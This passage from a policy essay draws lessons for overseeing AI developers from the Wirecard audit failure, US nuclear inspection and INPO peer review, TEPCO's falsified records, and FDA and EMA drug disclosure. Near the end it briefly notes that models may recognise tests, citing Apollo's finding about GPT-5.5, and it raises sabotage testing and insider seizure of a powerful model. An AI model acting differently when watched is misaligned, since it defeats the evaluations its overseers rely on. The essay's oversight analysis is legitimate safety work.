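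EY audited Wirecard for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the large sums that Wirecard claimed. Checking a balance with the bank is one of the most basic steps in an audit. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed companies as audit clients for two years.

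Several overseers could have intervened at Wirecard. The financial regulator, BaFin, treated it as a technology company and supervised only its banking subsidiary. When the Financial Times published a whistleblower's allegations in early 2019, BaFin temporarily banned investors from betting against the shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. It left the review of Wirecard's accounts to a small private panel, which assigned very few people to it. The head of the audit regulator traded Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's audits of the company, and later lost his job.

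A second auditor eventually helped. Under pressure from investors, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG in October 2019 to investigate. KPMG reported the following April that it could not verify most of the disputed profits, and EY refused to sign the company's next accounts. Germany has since abolished the private panel's role and given BaFin stronger powers to investigate companies' accounts itself.

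KPMG succeeded by asking a narrow question and demanding original evidence, and it could say publicly that the evidence was missing. Apollo similarly has the right to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. AI evaluators can also take the step that EY skipped and check a developer's claims with someone the developer doesn't control. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing a developer bought, and a company that a model attacked could supply its own logs. No outsider has a record of how a model behaved during training or which executive used it, so evaluators have to collect that evidence inside the company, before anyone has a reason to alter it.

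## Lessons from nuclear power and medicines

American nuclear inspectors have offices inside the power plants they oversee, and the law requires companies to admit them. An industry-run organisation also reviews the same plants confidentially. Drug companies must give regulators nearly everything they know about a new medicine, including trade secrets, and researchers have measured how well this disclosure works.

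### Inspectors inside the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's 95 operating reactors. Since 1978 it has stationed resident inspectors at the plants, and it says each plant has at least two. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Workers can bring them safety concerns directly. If the inspectors find something serious, the NRC can fine the company or shut the plant.

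A federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw gives the inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees. It also forbids staff to warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The NRC discourages inspectors from socialising with a company's employees and limits them to seven years at one plant, to keep them from growing too close to the company.

METR's team at Anthropic has much the same access as resident inspectors at a nuclear plant have, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. The arrangements differ more when an employee wants to report something. A plant worker can talk to a resident inspector without involving the company, while Apollo often has to involve OpenAI first.

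### A confidential reviewer run by the industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and urged the industry to police itself. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company licensed to run a commercial reactor belongs to it.

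In a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO says it evaluates each plant about every two years, using its own staff and engineers on loan from other companies. The reviewers watch operators handle simulated emergencies, compare the plant with the best in the industry and rate it from 1 to 5. They report the result to the company's chief executive but not to the public.

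The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is not independent of the companies it reviews. Member companies pay most of its budget of about $110 million, and their chief executives sit on its board. It can still put pressure on a company. Its reports go to an insurer that the companies own jointly, and a poor evaluation can raise a company's premiums. INPO can also take its complaints to a company's directors or suspend its membership.

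*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, examines the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The title refers to companies' fear that one accident could ruin them all. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in 1987, after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on companies' fear of the regulator. An industry reviewer for AI would probably also need the backing of a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum shares safety information among developers but doesn't inspect them.

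### What the regulator may read

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have a written agreement on sharing information. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's audit office, gives the most detailed account of how it worked. From 1990 the NRC required resident inspectors to read each INPO evaluation of their plant, compare it with their own findings and confirm that the company had reported any serious problem. Inspectors could not take the report away, copy it or use it as a basis for regulatory action.

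INPO wanted these limits because it thought staff would be less candid if the public could read its reports, and that companies would defend their reputations instead of looking for improvements. INPO must still make sure that the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that a company doesn't report.

This arrangement made the public less likely to learn about safety problems at nuclear plants. The NRC issues public notices when a fault at one plant might affect others. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the agency decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the companies privately. One case concerned faulty settings on valves that relieve pressure in a safety system. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

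In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' reports secret, because companies had supplied the information voluntarily and did not normally publish it. An AI developer that gives the US government information voluntarily could make the same argument for keeping it secret.

### Whether peer review made plants safer

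American reactors run far more reliably than they did in 1979. INPO reports that the typical plant is available to produce more than 93% of its potential output, workers' radiation doses are near record lows, and unplanned shutdowns have become much rarer, despite a rise in late 2023 and early 2024. The NRC placed only five of the 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

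It is hard to know how much of this is due to INPO. Resident inspectors, stricter NRC rules and INPO all arrived within a few years of one another. Operators also gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. Because every company joined INPO, there is no comparison group of similar plants without peer review. Most of the figures measure reliability, and a plant can run reliably while a dangerous fault develops.

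In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of an American football into the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The leak had gone on for years while NRC resident inspectors worked at the plant and INPO evaluated it. Both overseers shared a blind spot because they relied partly on the company to examine the lid, which they could seldom see. The owner later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the lid's condition.

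Peer review can also lead a regulator to do less. GAO found that the NRC cut back its special inspections of how companies managed their plants in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. The number fell from ten in 1981 to about three to six a year. One of these inspections, at Davis-Besse in 1984, examined management controls but missed the weaknesses behind a series of equipment failures there the next year. The NRC then switched to inspections that examined the equipment itself. Similarly, an auditor who checks only whether an AI developer follows its safety framework could fail to notice that a monitor doesn't work.

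The NRC may soon cut its inspections again. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* that a proposal would cut annual inspection hours by 40%, and those for emergency preparedness by 56%. Resident inspectors would stay. An NRC official argued that inspections now find little because companies run their programmes well. That may be true, but companies might run them less well if they expected fewer inspections. The White House also gained power to review the agency's safety rules, and a commissioner said the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

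### TEPCO's falsified records

Japan shows what can happen when a regulator protects the company it oversees. *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (New York Times, 2011) reports that Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked for General Electric at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, told Japan's nuclear regulator in 2000 that he believed someone was concealing a cracked steam dryer. The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), would have had to pay for costly repairs.

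Japan had recently passed a law to protect people who reported nuclear companies, but officials gave the informant's name to TEPCO late that year, against government policy, according to the Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002). Sources cited by the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International said the regulator could not at first confirm the claims because TEPCO had destroyed inspection records.

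The regulator announced on August 29, 2002 that TEPCO had falsified inspection reports for years, according to *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* in Nuke Info Tokyo, which is published by a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The announcement came almost 26 months after the informant's letter. A Japanese newspaper claimed that officials had helped TEPCO hide the information, according to *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis*. In 2007 TEPCO admitted that it had falsified technical data nearly 200 times between 1977 and 2002, but the three-year limit for punishing it had passed, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

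In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament reported the next year that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the plant's operator. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but it didn't make TEPCO act.

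The commission also found that in 1993 another government body, which advised on nuclear safety, had asked the power companies to write the justification for not preparing for a long power cut. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas to fire or explosions. Japan's regulator knew about these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

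The regulator did not act despite a whistleblower, advice from a foreign government and its own warnings about tsunamis. Telling another overseer would have helped only if that overseer had been willing to confront TEPCO. The US Commerce Department is in a somewhat similar position to the Japanese ministry, since it both promotes American AI exports and houses the government's main civilian testers of AI models.

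### What drug companies file

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal results, its plan for the trial and details of how it makes the drug. It must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. AI developers have no equivalent duty before their staff begin to use a new model.

To sell a drug in the United States, a company gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports of all its relevant trials, including the ones that failed, and data on individual patients. FDA statisticians often re-run the company's calculations. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has traditionally relied more on the company's own analyses, but in 2022 it began a pilot to examine raw trial data itself.

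American, European and Japanese regulators accept the same basic file, which has five parts:

1. Forms and other documents specific to each country or region
2. Summaries
3. How the company makes the drug and checks its quality
4. Laboratory and animal studies
5. Trials in people

Most of the trade secrets are in the third part, and the evidence on whether the drug harms patients is mainly in the fourth and fifth. AI developers could similarly put training methods in a separate section that fewer overseers see, although a reviewer looking for the cause of misalignment would still need to read it.

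After approving a drug, the FDA publishes its reviewers' reports. It removes trade secrets, such as manufacturing methods, and information that could identify patients. The EMA has published the companies' own trial reports for some drugs since 2016, though it paused publication for most drugs between 2018 and 2023. A company that wants a passage withheld must explain why releasing it would harm the company commercially. In the first year, the EMA removed commercial information from only about 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages it published. AI developers now have much more freedom to decide what counts as confidential.

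### How the two regulators share files

The FDA and the EMA have exchanged confidential files since 2003 under an arrangement in which each promises not to publish what the other sends. Their staff hold regular calls on subjects such as cancer drugs. The FDA has generally asked for a company's consent before sharing its trade secrets. In 2017 the two sides extended the arrangement so that the FDA could send the EMA complete factory inspection reports, including trade secrets. They also began to rely on each other's inspections, which saves effort but means that one agency checks a factory instead of two.

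Separate decisions by national regulators have sometimes prevented serious harm. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, companies in West Germany, Britain and elsewhere sold thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. An American company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety until the company gave up. If the FDA had accepted other countries' judgement, many American children would have been harmed. Regulators should therefore reach their own conclusions even when they share evidence.

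Regulators have also failed to protect confidential information. In 2011 an FDA chemist admitted trading shares using confidential information about upcoming drug decisions. In December 2020 hackers stole files on Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine from the EMA, and some appeared online the next month. The EMA said someone had altered some of the documents before posting them. An AI regulator would face similar threats, and might want to publish a digital fingerprint of each file so that outsiders could detect altered copies.

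### What doctors could not see

For years regulators knew more about antidepressants than the doctors who prescribed them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared FDA reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with the results published in medical journals.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
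|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, while the FDA counted 51%. The published articles made the drugs look about 32% more effective on average than the FDA's data did. The study did not establish whether authors, companies or journals were responsible for the unpublished trials. Each drug still did better than a placebo when the researchers combined the FDA's results, so the study doesn't show that the drugs are ineffective.

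An update by Turner and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The FDA considered 15 of them negative. Journals reported seven of those as negative, a clear improvement on the earlier study, but two appeared as if positive and six remained unpublished.

The FDA had the full results and used them to decide whether to approve the drugs, so confidential disclosure worked for the regulator. It did little for doctors until Turner and colleagues compared those results with the published ones. AI developers can also choose which tests to publish. If a company ran ten tests for sabotage and published only the six that its model passed, a regulator with all ten results would know about the four failures, but customers would not unless the regulator told them.

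### A deadline that few enforced

A 2007 US law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post the results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing the main data collection. The FDA can fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for missing the deadline, so posting results a year late could cost a sponsor over $3.6 million.

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019. Only 1,722 (41%) met the deadline, and 2,686 (64%) had submitted results, on time or late. Compliance did not improve after July 2018. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials did better than those that ran few, probably because they had staff who knew the rules.

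The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law requiring sponsors to report trial results. It had not yet imposed a fine. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department audited 72 trials that the National Institutes of Health had run or funded. Sponsors had reported results on time in 35 of them, late in 12 and not at all in 25. The institutes kept funding new research by people who had not reported.

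### What AI overseers could copy

Experience with the reporting law suggests that a penalty nobody uses has little effect. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but only if the attorney general goes to court. A smaller daily fine that started automatically after a missed deadline, combined with a public list of late reports, would probably work better. Enforcing deadlines takes little technical skill, because anyone can see whether a report is missing.

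Protecting informants takes more than a law, since TEPCO learned the informant's name from officials who were supposed to keep it secret. An AI overseer could let employees report through an independent office that passes on the evidence but not their names. Rewards can also help. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former employee of the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company was inventing test data. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and agreed to pay $500 million, and Thakur received about $48 million. The case also shows that inspectors have to visit laboratories, because a company can make up its raw data.

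A standard file would make it easier to notice what a developer had left out. It would also let researchers compare overseers, as they have compared bank examiners. Developers could register each important safety test before running it and then give a regulator all the transcripts, including those from tests they didn't publish. The regulator could re-score a sample, as FDA statisticians re-run companies' calculations, and so depend less on the developer's summary, although the developer would still have chosen the tests.

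### Where the comparison fails

A pill has the same ingredients years after its trials and a reactor changes slowly, but a frontier developer may replace its best model several times between two INPO visits to a nuclear plant. The FDA aims to finish most reviews of new drugs about ten months after accepting the file. If reviewing an AI model took that long, competitors would probably have matched the model by the end of the review. Overseers of AI therefore need something closer to the daily access of a nuclear plant's resident inspector than to a single review before release.

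Another difference between drugs and AI models is that a model may recognise when it is being tested. Apollo found signs that GPT-5.5 often suspected a test, so a regulator with perfect records of every test could still be wrong about how a model behaves elsewhere. Nuclear engineers know which failures lead to a meltdown and can measure temperature and pressure, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of whether an AI model is misaligned.

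Secrecy is a bigger problem in AI as well. Drug companies publish the formulas of their medicines in patents, which stop competitors from copying them for a time. AI developers rely much more on keeping their methods secret, so a leak from a regulator could do them more harm. American power companies mostly served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they could share good practice without losing customers. Frontier developers compete directly, and sharing a better way to supervise AI agents might also help a competitor build better products.

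Nuclear power and medicines don't offer much guidance on insider power grabs. Their regulators look mainly for error, neglect and fraud, and a company's leaders can't use a reactor or a pill to take over a government. A resident inspector at an AI company would need instructions, which nuclear inspectors have never needed, for what to do if the chief executive takes sole control of a powerful model.
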